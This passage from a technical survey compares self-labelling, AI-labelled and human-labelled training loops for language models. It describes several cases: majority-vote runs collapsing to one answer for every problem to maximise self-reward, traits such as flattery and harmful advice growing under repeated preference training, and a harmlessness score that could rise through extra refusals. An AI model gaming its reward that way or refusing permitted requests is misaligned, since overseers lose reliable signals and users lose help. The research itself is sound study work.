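The DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving slowly. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once. On MATH, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data (over 1,500 steps).

As accuracy fell, the self-generated reward suddenly rose, along with the KL divergence from the starting model. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all the answers to each problem are the same.

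The model learned a shortcut that worked for every problem. It settled on a single answer, which need not have been its first choice for any of them. Self-confirmation on individual problems does not fully describe this outcome, because it would leave the model certain of a different answer to each problem, some right and some wrong. The run included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it did not prevent the collapse.

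*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar failures. Majority voting collapsed on both MATH and a 14,000-problem version of DAPO, and the answers became short. In one example, the model reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer, apparently to match its other samples. The paper's method reduced the problem by using original and reworded versions of each question to supervise each other, while training on both versions without this cross-checking did not reduce it.

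*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports failures under prolonged training in every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model remained stable only with majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its certainty about its next tokens.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, to find the peak. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same point.
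- **Fixing the labels.** They took all the votes from the starting model before training and never updated them. This was much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes.
- **Using easier problems.** They trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model agreed with itself most often. Three passes, or about 1,090 steps, brought no collapse, and accuracy was comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

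Fixed labels worked, which suggests that updating the labels caused much of the instability and added little accuracy. Fixed votes can still be wrong, but the model cannot make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

The size of the problem set also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, for nearly all the problems, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stopped once the votes became unanimous. In a large set, there are still problems on which the model's answers vary, so a shortcut that works on every problem continues to earn reward.

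### Measuring self-confirmation

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes three measures of what goes wrong. For each sampled answer, r is the reward used in training, r* is the reward the answer should get, and r̃ is the reward it would get from the model that wrote it.

- **Reward noise** is the average of |r − r*|. It is 0 if every reward is right and 1 if every reward is as wrong as possible.
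- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average of |r − r̃|. It is 1 if the training rewards are exactly those the model would give itself.
- **Reward balance** is FN/FP − p/(1 − p). FN is the average reward missing from correct answers, FP is the average excess reward for wrong ones, and p is the share of correct answers. Negative values are meant to show a tilt towards over-reward.

The invented example below has 16 answers to a problem whose correct result is 15.

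| Final result | Answers | Correct reward | Reward from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other wrong results | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The vote gives the wrong reward to 13 of the 16 answers, so the noise is 0.81. If the three stray answers had also been 12, every reward would have been wrong. So when the vote is wrong, more agreement makes the labels worse.

In ordinary voting, coupling is 1 by definition because the model's own vote sets the training rewards, so the high coupling that Tan and colleagues report for it is not an experimental finding. The important question is whether coupling on wrong votes falls once other models take part.

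The balance measure is harder to interpret. In this example it is 5/8 − 5/11, or +0.17. A positive value should indicate under-reward, but the vote over-rewards eight answers and under-rewards five. A majority vote cannot produce a negative value on a single problem, so the reported tilt towards over-reward presumably comes from combining problems. Adding a problem that the model gets right 14 times out of 16 changes the balance from +0.17 to −0.84, even though the vote makes no errors on it. The measure can therefore move towards over-reward just because the model gets better at other problems.

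Tan and colleagues tested each factor separately by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, noise grew during training and the errors shifted towards over-reward.

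They also ran majority voting while correcting some of its errors. This evidence does not depend on the balance formula.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting all the under-rewards helped about as much as correcting 30% of the over-rewards. Part of the reason is that there are at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards, because a wrong answer that wins the vote must be at least as common as the right one.

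Correcting all over-rewards gives zero reward to every answer to a problem with a wrong vote, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The model still reached 96.0%, compared with 93.2% in a separate run that used correct answers for every problem. If a labeller could detect its wrong votes, it would only need to skip them.

### Pooling votes from several models

Tan and colleagues' remedy, RLER, trains several copies of the starting model together. The main experiment used two copies, each supplying 8 of the 16 answers per problem:

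1. The copies train on different problems, which makes them gradually diverge.
2. The method combines their answers and takes the most common result as the label.
3. Each reward is a mixture of a yes-or-no vote and the answer's share of the combined sample. The vote counts for more when the copies are confident.
4. The method trains on fewer of the winning answers when confidence is low.
5. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

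If α is the confidence in the winning result, the reward is

r = α × (1 if the answer won, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (its share of the combined sample)

With α = 0.5, a winning answer with half the sample gets a reward of 0.75 instead of 1, and a losing answer with 30% gets 0.15 instead of 0. A confident mistake still gets a high reward if both copies make it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, averaged over six mathematics tests. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

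| Method | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| *Co-rewarding* | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER beats the best earlier self-rewarding method by 2.2 percentage points and trails training on correct answers by 1.4, which the paper reports as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%. A model that judged its own answers in words ended up at about half its starting accuracy, which is a warning for preference loops.

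Training was also much steadier with RLER than with ordinary voting at the same sampling temperature. The variance in accuracy among checkpoints around the best one was 2.1 with RLER and 32.1 with ordinary voting. The copies disagreed most where disagreement was useful, since coupling stayed near 1 when the combined vote was right and fell substantially when it was wrong.

The remaining gap was much larger on the arithmetic problems, which Tan and colleagues wrote themselves because models may have seen popular tests during pre-training. (The same concern applies to TTRL's result on MATH-500.) Four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary voting, 60.4% for the best earlier method and 93.2% for training on correct answers. Pooling the votes without the other changes gave 67.6%, so pooling accounts for most of the gain over ordinary voting.

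Two copies need about twice the memory of one, although total computation is similar because they split the same number of samples. Copies of one model also start with the same mistakes. Pooling models that were trained differently might remove more of these shared errors, but Tan and colleagues' copies all begin from the same model.

### Loss of variety

RLER raised average accuracy but slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve in eight attempts. Training on ordinary votes had a much larger effect on arithmetic. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 41.5% of single attempts right and solved 89.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. After training, it got 57.4% of single attempts right but solved only 60.2% of problems at least once in 16. It solved most problems either nearly every time or not at all.

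At least 29% of the problems went from solvable within 16 attempts to unsolved. Through self-confirmation, the model became more consistent and more accurate on average, but it stopped finding some correct answers that it used to find occasionally. RLER reduced this decline, ending with 75.8% of problems solved within 16 attempts. Training on correct answers raised that figure to 95.5%, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove these less frequent correct answers.

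Loops without rewards or preference labels can also lose variety. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on self-generated text for ten rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Errors could therefore pass from round to round only through the text.

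Researchers measured the variety of 50 kinds of sentence construction by entropy, which is higher when a model uses more constructions more evenly. After ten rounds, the rarest quarter of constructions in the Llama model's text kept 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared earlier than basic sentence patterns. Irregular English verb forms fell by 42.7%. The sampling settings favoured likely words, which probably sped up these losses.

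Guo and colleagues tracked another measure, how consistently the model expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by round 3, then fell to 0.31 by round 10, so an experiment that stopped after three rounds would have shown only the improvement.

Selecting better text kept the consistency score higher. When the researchers used a larger model, Llama 2 13B, to rate the passages and kept the best 70%, the score was still 0.48 after ten rounds. Keeping a random 70% gave 0.33, about the same as no filter. Llama 2 13B was never trained on the loop's output, so the way it rated passages could not drift.

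Guo and colleagues also cite a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as evidence of lost variety. The exponent measures how quickly word frequencies drop from the most common word to the rarest. A lower exponent normally means a more even distribution, which would suggest more variety, so the sentence constructions are the clearer evidence.

### Do traits grow or fade?

A model can lose variety without every one of its habits growing stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits and trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, harmful advice and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

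GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 on answers to 12 questions. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, its score rose at least 15 points above the seed-trained model's.

In the main supervised experiments, each round trained a fresh copy of the initial model to imitate the previous model's answers. Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, mystical bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Superstitious optimism grew in two runs that began with 24 seed examples, but it faded almost to zero with 26. In one set of runs, flattery and hopelessness grew with particular amounts of data, while the other four traits tested showed no sustained growth.

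Growth was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues reran cases in which a trait had grown, using the same seed-trained model but new random choices, and the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seed-trained model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170. In a related test with free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

Roe and colleagues used DPO, a form of preference training, and always labeled the newest model's answer as better than the initial model's. When each round continued from the latest model, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly across many settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely changed. When each round restarted from the initial model, growth mostly disappeared. The exception was a setting with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped after the second round.

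The trait's growth often damaged the writing. In one supervised run, the answers became little more than strings of lucky emojis. Preference-trained models usually remained coherent, but their sentences became much shorter. Their range of plausible next words increased at first, so the trait did not grow simply because the models settled on one response.

In these experiments, a fixed rule chose the winning answer, so there was no self-annotation. The rule still resembles labelling by implicit reward against the initial model, because that reward is higher on average for the newest model's answers than for the initial model's. The growth therefore shows what can happen when labels keep favouring the direction in which the model has already moved. In a real loop, both answers come from the current model, and the labels may favour that direction less consistently.

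### Differences that could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in where each round starts and what the model learns from.

| Experiment | Each round starts from | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, updated votes on DAPO | Latest model | Current model's votes | Early gain, then collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues, fixed votes on DAPO | Latest model | Starting model's votes | Stable gain |
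| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Initial model | Previous model's answers | Traits mostly persist or fade |
| Roe and colleagues, continual documents | Latest model | Previous model's documents | No clear growth |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | Latest model | Newest answer beats initial answer | Several traits grow |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | Initial model | Newest answer beats initial answer | Mostly no growth |
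| Guo and colleagues | Initial model | Previous model's text | Rare forms disappear |

Roe and colleagues attribute growth mainly to continual training, but they found no clear growth in their document test, even though every round continued from the latest model. Continual training seems to be most dangerous when the training signal also keeps pushing the model in one direction. Preference labels and votes do this, unlike imitation, and their effects accumulate when each round continues from the latest model.

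Restarting limits how much the model can change in one round, but it does not bring back rare forms that are missing from the previous model's text. This explains how traits can stay level in one experiment while variety falls in another.

The number of rounds is a poor way to compare loops. In the Mistral experiment by Kim and colleagues, the model labelled answers to 58,000 prompts but updated its labels only three times. Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after fewer than 10,000 problems, but by then it had updated the labels several hundred times, once per step. Frequent updates give the model more chances to influence its own labels, so preference loops with a few long rounds may avoid this kind of collapse. They can still build up shared errors within each round.

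Small-seed preference loops usually continue from the latest model and train on preferences, and Roe and colleagues saw traits grow under this combination. A long test could restart some runs from the seed-trained model in each round and let others continue from the latest model, with the same labelling rule and number of pairs. Held-out human pairs would show whether restarting prevents drift, and repeated samples for each prompt would show whether it also preserves variety. Another option, which Roe and colleagues suggest but have not tested, is to alternate rounds of DPO with supervised training on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset.

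## Direct comparisons of self-made, human and reward-model labels

Papers on self-labelling often conclude that a model's own labels can replace other supervision. That conclusion can mean four different things, and each needs a different experiment to test it.

| Claim | Comparison that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Self-made labels reduce the number of human labels needed | Train on increasing numbers of human labels, with and without self-made labels, and count how many each version needs to reach the same quality |
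| They remove the need for a separate reward model | Train a reward model on the same human labels, have it and the model label the same outputs, and train on each set |
| They remove the need for human labels | Compare a human-labelled run with one that uses no human preference data at any stage, including the starting model's earlier training |
| They are better than human labels | Label the same outputs both ways and have other people judge the final models |

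The labeller comparisons in *Spread Preference Annotation* and SAIL concern the second claim, but neither used a reward model trained on the loop's own seed set. Lin and colleagues trained a self-labelling model and a separate reward model on the same data, and Gemma 2B had a higher win rate when the reward model supplied the labels. Most other direct comparisons test the third and fourth claims.

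### AI labels against human labels, with people as judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) changed the source of the labels and kept nearly everything else the same. They took existing pairs of answers from three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful chatbot answers and harmless chatbot answers. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, by reinforcement learning.

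Three human raters judged the results for each prompt. They ranked the summaries and helpful answers, and marked each answer in the third task as harmful or harmless.

| Task and comparison | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
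| Helpful answers: AI labels beat the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: human labels beat the starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

AI and human labels worked equally well on the first two tasks, and AI labels worked better on the third, harmlessness. That is the only result here that supports the fourth claim. The harmless rate is a narrow measure, because a model could raise it by refusing more requests without becoming more useful.

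The reward models trained on AI labels did this well despite agreeing with held-out human choices less often than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% versus 79.3% on summaries, 67.8% versus 76.0% on helpful answers, and 69.7% versus 72.1% on harmless answers. A labeller's agreement with people therefore does not reliably predict the quality of the model trained on its labels.

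The labeller had gone through instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Human preferences still influenced its labels, because Lee and colleagues chose the wording of each labelling prompt by checking the labels against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task. On summaries, agreement with the human labels ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt. The experiment shows that developers can train on AI labels alone, but it used thousands of human labels to choose the labeller's prompts.

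Adding AI labels to the human ones did not help on summaries. The model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, a difference that chance could explain.

### When the labeller is the starting model

PaLM 2 Large is far bigger than the model it helped to train, so the main experiment does not test self-made labels. Lee and colleagues came closer to doing so by having PaLM 2 Extra-Small label the summaries. Its labels matched people's on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large labeller. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, the smaller model picked the same position 56% of the time, so they averaged its results over both orders.

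The trained model still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. After the length correction, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeller. The labeller and the starting model were differently fine-tuned versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so this run was not quite self-labelling either.

On helpful answers, the labeller and the starting model were the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved copy of the model. This run also had no reward model. For each new answer, the researchers asked the labeller for a score from 1 to 10, read off the probability it gave to each score, and computed the average:

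s(y|x) = Σ i × P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

If the labeller gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the answer gets 7.5. Averaging preserves small differences that a single written score would hide. Reinforcement learning then used the average, rescaled to between −1 and 1, as the reward.

People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model trained on human labels had scored 64% against the same starting model, but this compares the two trained models only indirectly. The result is strong evidence that a model can improve using its own judgment, because people judged the answers and the preferences did not come from earlier reinforcement learning. However, the labeller was frozen throughout, so the run did not test what happens when a model's judgment changes along with its answers.

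On summaries, people preferred the model trained on direct scores to one trained with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. The same small AI labeller produced both the direct scores and the labels used to train the reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses information when it learns the labeller's preferences, and becomes outdated as the trained model's answers change. The result doesn't show how direct scores compare with a reward model trained on human labels.

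### A judge trained on deliberately flawed answers

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without human preference labels. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who developed CREAM.) They avoided the problem of unreliable labels by constructing pairs in which one answer should be worse:

1. A language model answers a user's instruction.
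2. It writes a related but different instruction and answers that one well. The second answer is then probably a poor response to the original instruction.
3. The judge compares the two answers 15 times, giving its reasoning each time.
4. The researchers keep one judgment that picks the intended winner. If there is none, they drop the pair.
5. They train a fresh copy of the original judge on the judgments they kept, and the new judge writes the judgments for the next round.

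The judge started as Llama 3 70B Instruct, and the training pairs came from 20,582 user instructions that call for reasoning. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 10,000 human annotations. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
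| Synthetic pairs, 1 round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, 5 rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 3 rounds | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| HelpSteer2, reward model that outputs only a score | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored higher. The judge trained on synthetic pairs overtook it only after more rounds. Most of that advantage came from Chat Hard, and the judge trained on human labels remained clearly better at reasoning. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly higher than either judge. The two training sets also contained different prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label source.

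Over the five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose by 12.9 points, but its agreement with people's choices between MT-Bench answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Disagreement among people limits how high that agreement can go, but most of what the judge learned evidently did not help it predict their choices.

Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a judge on the human-labelled HelpSteer2 data and having it write the judgments. This did not clearly beat the version without human labels, and they do not explain why. One possible reason is that the way each pair is built already determines its label. A better first judge can therefore change only which explanations enter the training set and which pairs are dropped. If each round also restarted from the original model, as in the main experiment, nothing else from the human-labelled training would carry over.

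Mixing HelpSteer2 with synthetic pairs made little difference. In one-round tests, HelpSteer2 alone scored 85.6 and five mixtures scored between 83.3 and 85.8, with no consistent trend as the human share rose.

The starting model had already learned human preferences in its earlier training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences". Their result therefore shows that a developer can improve such a judge without collecting new labels, but not that human labels were unnecessary in the first place.

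### Choosing labels that predict one another

A stricter test begins with a pretrained model that has had no instruction tuning or preference training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used such models to label data with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

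Suppose there are four statements to label as true or false: honesty is more harmless than lying, lying is more harmless than honesty, writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. If the model sees honesty labelled as more harmless than lying, it will predict that correct code is labelled as more harmless than test-hacking, because both labels fit its concept of "harmless". A labelling that favours honesty but also test-hacking follows no obvious rule, so the model predicts it poorly.

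ICM scores a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label and α is a positive weight. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, show the model the labelled ones in its prompt, and take the label it finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, choose the consistent combination with the highest score.
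4. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The search can revisit earlier labels, so it can recover from a bad start. The check for contradictions was essential on preference pairs because, without it, the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

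Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset.

| Task | Supplied labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution correct?) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this claim true?) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (which answer is more helpful and harmless?) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

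Alpaca is the only one of these tasks about preferences, and the only one on which ICM beat the supplied labels. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people, so ICM beat individual annotators at predicting a group's verdict. Training labels with several votes each might have removed ICM's advantage. Unlike answers to factual questions, preference labels have no standard of correctness apart from human judgment, so "better than human labels" can only mean closer to more carefully collected human labels.

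Accuracy does not fully explain why the ICM labels are useful. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the supplied labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, models prompted with the corrupted labels did substantially worse. The errors in the ICM labels probably fall where the model would have been wrong anyway, whereas random errors also fall on easy examples.

### An assistant without human preference labels

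Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs with the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, though the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

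The judge was the reward model Anthropic uses in production for Claude 4 Opus, with no human raters. If it shares preferences with the pretrained Sonnet model, it could rate the ICM assistant higher than people would. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is more convincing in this respect, though its models are much older.

Testing the reward models directly gives a rough idea of how many human labels ICM can save. On RewardBench, a Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ICM-trained reward model beat the one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% and was still slightly ahead of the one trained on 5,000. Matching ICM therefore took between 512 and 5,000 human labels with Sonnet, and would take more than 5,000 with Haiku.

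ICM cannot discover a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guesses. Even a small seed set could have conveyed this rule.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods. It treats the pretrained model as a source of prior expectations and coherent labels as those that best fit these expectations. Choosing the labels requires no supervision, but the paper calls the method semi-supervised as part of the full training pipeline. People also write the task description, and Wen and colleagues say people would still need to check whether the model interprets it as intended.

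*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgments, where people's frameworks differ. Coherent labels could consistently reflect one moral view without reflecting what most people think.

### Simpler methods and a failed reproduction

In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked how much of ICM's success depends on its search. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The random label carried no information, so the example seems to have helped by making the task and answer format clear.

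A simple method that fed the model's predictions back into its prompt and removed contradictions recovered 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on the supplied labels. The original datasets are poor tests of ICM because methods that use much less compute come almost as close to the human-labelled result as ICM does.

The outcome changed when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Models trained on the supplied labels gained around 10 points. Models trained on self-made labels mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the self-made labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the models still did not benefit from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models can learn something new from large sets of correct labels, whereas training on self-made labels only brings out knowledge they already have.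 They did not test ICM at this scale.

Critics failed to reproduce ICM's result on Alpaca with the official code and the original settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. Finding the peak in order to stop there would require labelled examples, which the method is meant to do without. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule grouped answers by their true labels, so information about the correct answers leaked into a supposedly unsupervised method. One of the critics, Fabien Roger, also co-wrote the ICM paper.

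Many of the same researchers then ran harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), using datasets in which another distinction was more prominent than the one they wanted to elicit. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. The researchers tested the feedback method, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for ICM, so the result applies to ICM only indirectly.

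In preference data, length or tone could be the wrong distinction, as political leaning was here. Canavan and colleagues found that adding labelled examples of an easier task, or combining several unsupervised predictors, helped only partly. Their labelled examples came from a different task, whereas a seed set labels the preference of interest directly, so it may be better at ruling out such distinctions.

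### Combining human and AI labels

Developers can also split the labeling between a model and people, sending people only the pairs that the model is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose language model first labels all the pairs. A reward model then learns from those labels, and its scores on the same pairs help identify which labels are probably wrong. People correct these, and the process repeats. The paper reports that this matches the quality of full human annotation with much less human work. The language model's consistent biases can still go uncorrected, because the reward model learns them from its labels.

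Another approach uses human labels to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) pairs a small human-labelled set with a larger AI-labelled one, and counts the AI labels as biased wherever the AI's probability of preferring an answer differs from people's.

Suppose an AI labeller prefers the longer answer in 70% of 20,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, labelled by both the AI and people, the AI prefers the longer answer in 72% and people in 60%. Subtracting the 12-point gap from 70% gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer answer in 58% of the 20,000 pairs. But the estimate of the gap uses only 500 human labels, which limits its precision. If the AI and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 630 human labels, or 750 with the best possible weighting, so the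 20,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 130 to 250 more human labels would.

*ABC-Align* (2026) applies a correction of this type to preference training. It cites a proof that, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that fully removes the bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. This condition probably holds when a model labels its own outputs. Loops such as *Spread Preference Annotation* can use far more self-made pairs than seed pairs because they make no such correction, but the labeller's bias therefore stays in the training data. *ABC-Align* reports that its method beats the alternatives at every proportion of true labels, with the largest lead where true labels are scarcest. It also cites a result that a standard correction can do worse than using the true labels alone if the AI labels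 correlate too weakly with them.

The same number of AI and human labels can differ in cost. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's prices, less than a tenth of the price of a human label. At a ratio of ten to one, 5,000 AI labels cost as much as 500 human ones, which is close to the comparison in which ICM did better with both Claude models. ICM's actual cost may be quite different, because its original version needs hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model.

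*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives a mathematical rule for choosing which examples should get exact human labels and which should get human comparisons when the budget is limited. In a comparison, people are paid less to say which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. The developer can also use the AI labels themselves at little cost. Comparisons can miss large errors, because both AI labels can be wrong in the same direction and the better one may still be far from the truth.

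## What developers report from production models

Meta used over a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, which it released in 2023. That is far more than any small-seed loop uses, yet the model still lost skills between rounds. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since described production models that judge their own answers during training. The companies explain how they start the labeller and what outside information they use to correct it, but they report few measurements.

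### Llama 2's lost rhymes

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat models, V1 to V5. In each round, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer. In the last round, it added reinforcement learning as a second stage. Meta kept collecting human comparisons of the latest model's answers so that the scores would stay accurate. The cycle of sampling, labelling and training is the same as in self-annotation, but the labels came from separate reward models trained on human comparisons.

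Meta trained V3 only on samples from V2. V3 improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. In later rounds, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, and it reports that this solved the problem. The evidence is weak because the developers noticed the loss by reading outputs and published no figures for the loss or the recovery. They also improved the reward models and collected more prompts over the same period, so the older samples may not fully explain the recovery.

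The episode still suggests that fresh human labels do not prevent forgetting. They can keep a labeller in line with people's preferences, but a skill can fade if the latest round contains few examples of it. Perhaps few of V2's best samples were rhyming poems. SAIL replays human seed pairs, whereas Meta brought back the model's own samples, which could preserve earlier skills without new human judgments.

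One production labeller, Meta's helpfulness reward model, picked the answer people preferred in 63.2% of held-out pairs from Meta's own helpfulness data. Its accuracy was 80.7% when people had rated one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference or were unsure. A low average can therefore result from closely matched answers as well as from a poor labeller.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a similar loss in ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. Before reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself ChatGLM. Afterwards, it called itself "an AI assistant". The developers suspected that the two training stages used different kinds of data, or that the reward model did not capture such details. They already used a penalty to limit how far the model moved overall from the reference model. They proposed adding a second training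 objective, predicting the next word of example texts, which can protect specific behaviour.

### Written principles in place of labels

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to reduce the number of human labels needed to make a model harmless. People write a list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A preference model is trained on these choices and provides the reward for reinforcement learning. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

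Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives "Is the answer truthful?" as an example of such a principle. Principles can replace labels because one sentence like this can cover any number of prompts. But the model has to interpret the sentence, while a seed pair directly shows which answer someone preferred. If the model misunderstands a principle, it can repeat the mistake in every label that depends on it.

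In May 2023, Anthropic published the principles it used for Claude. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Lambert points out that these principles are an input to training, not a description of the finished model's behaviour. Finding out whether Claude has drifted from them requires testing it. The research also continued to use human data. In the follow-up paper *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's researchers thank the staff and workers at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for providing most of their data.

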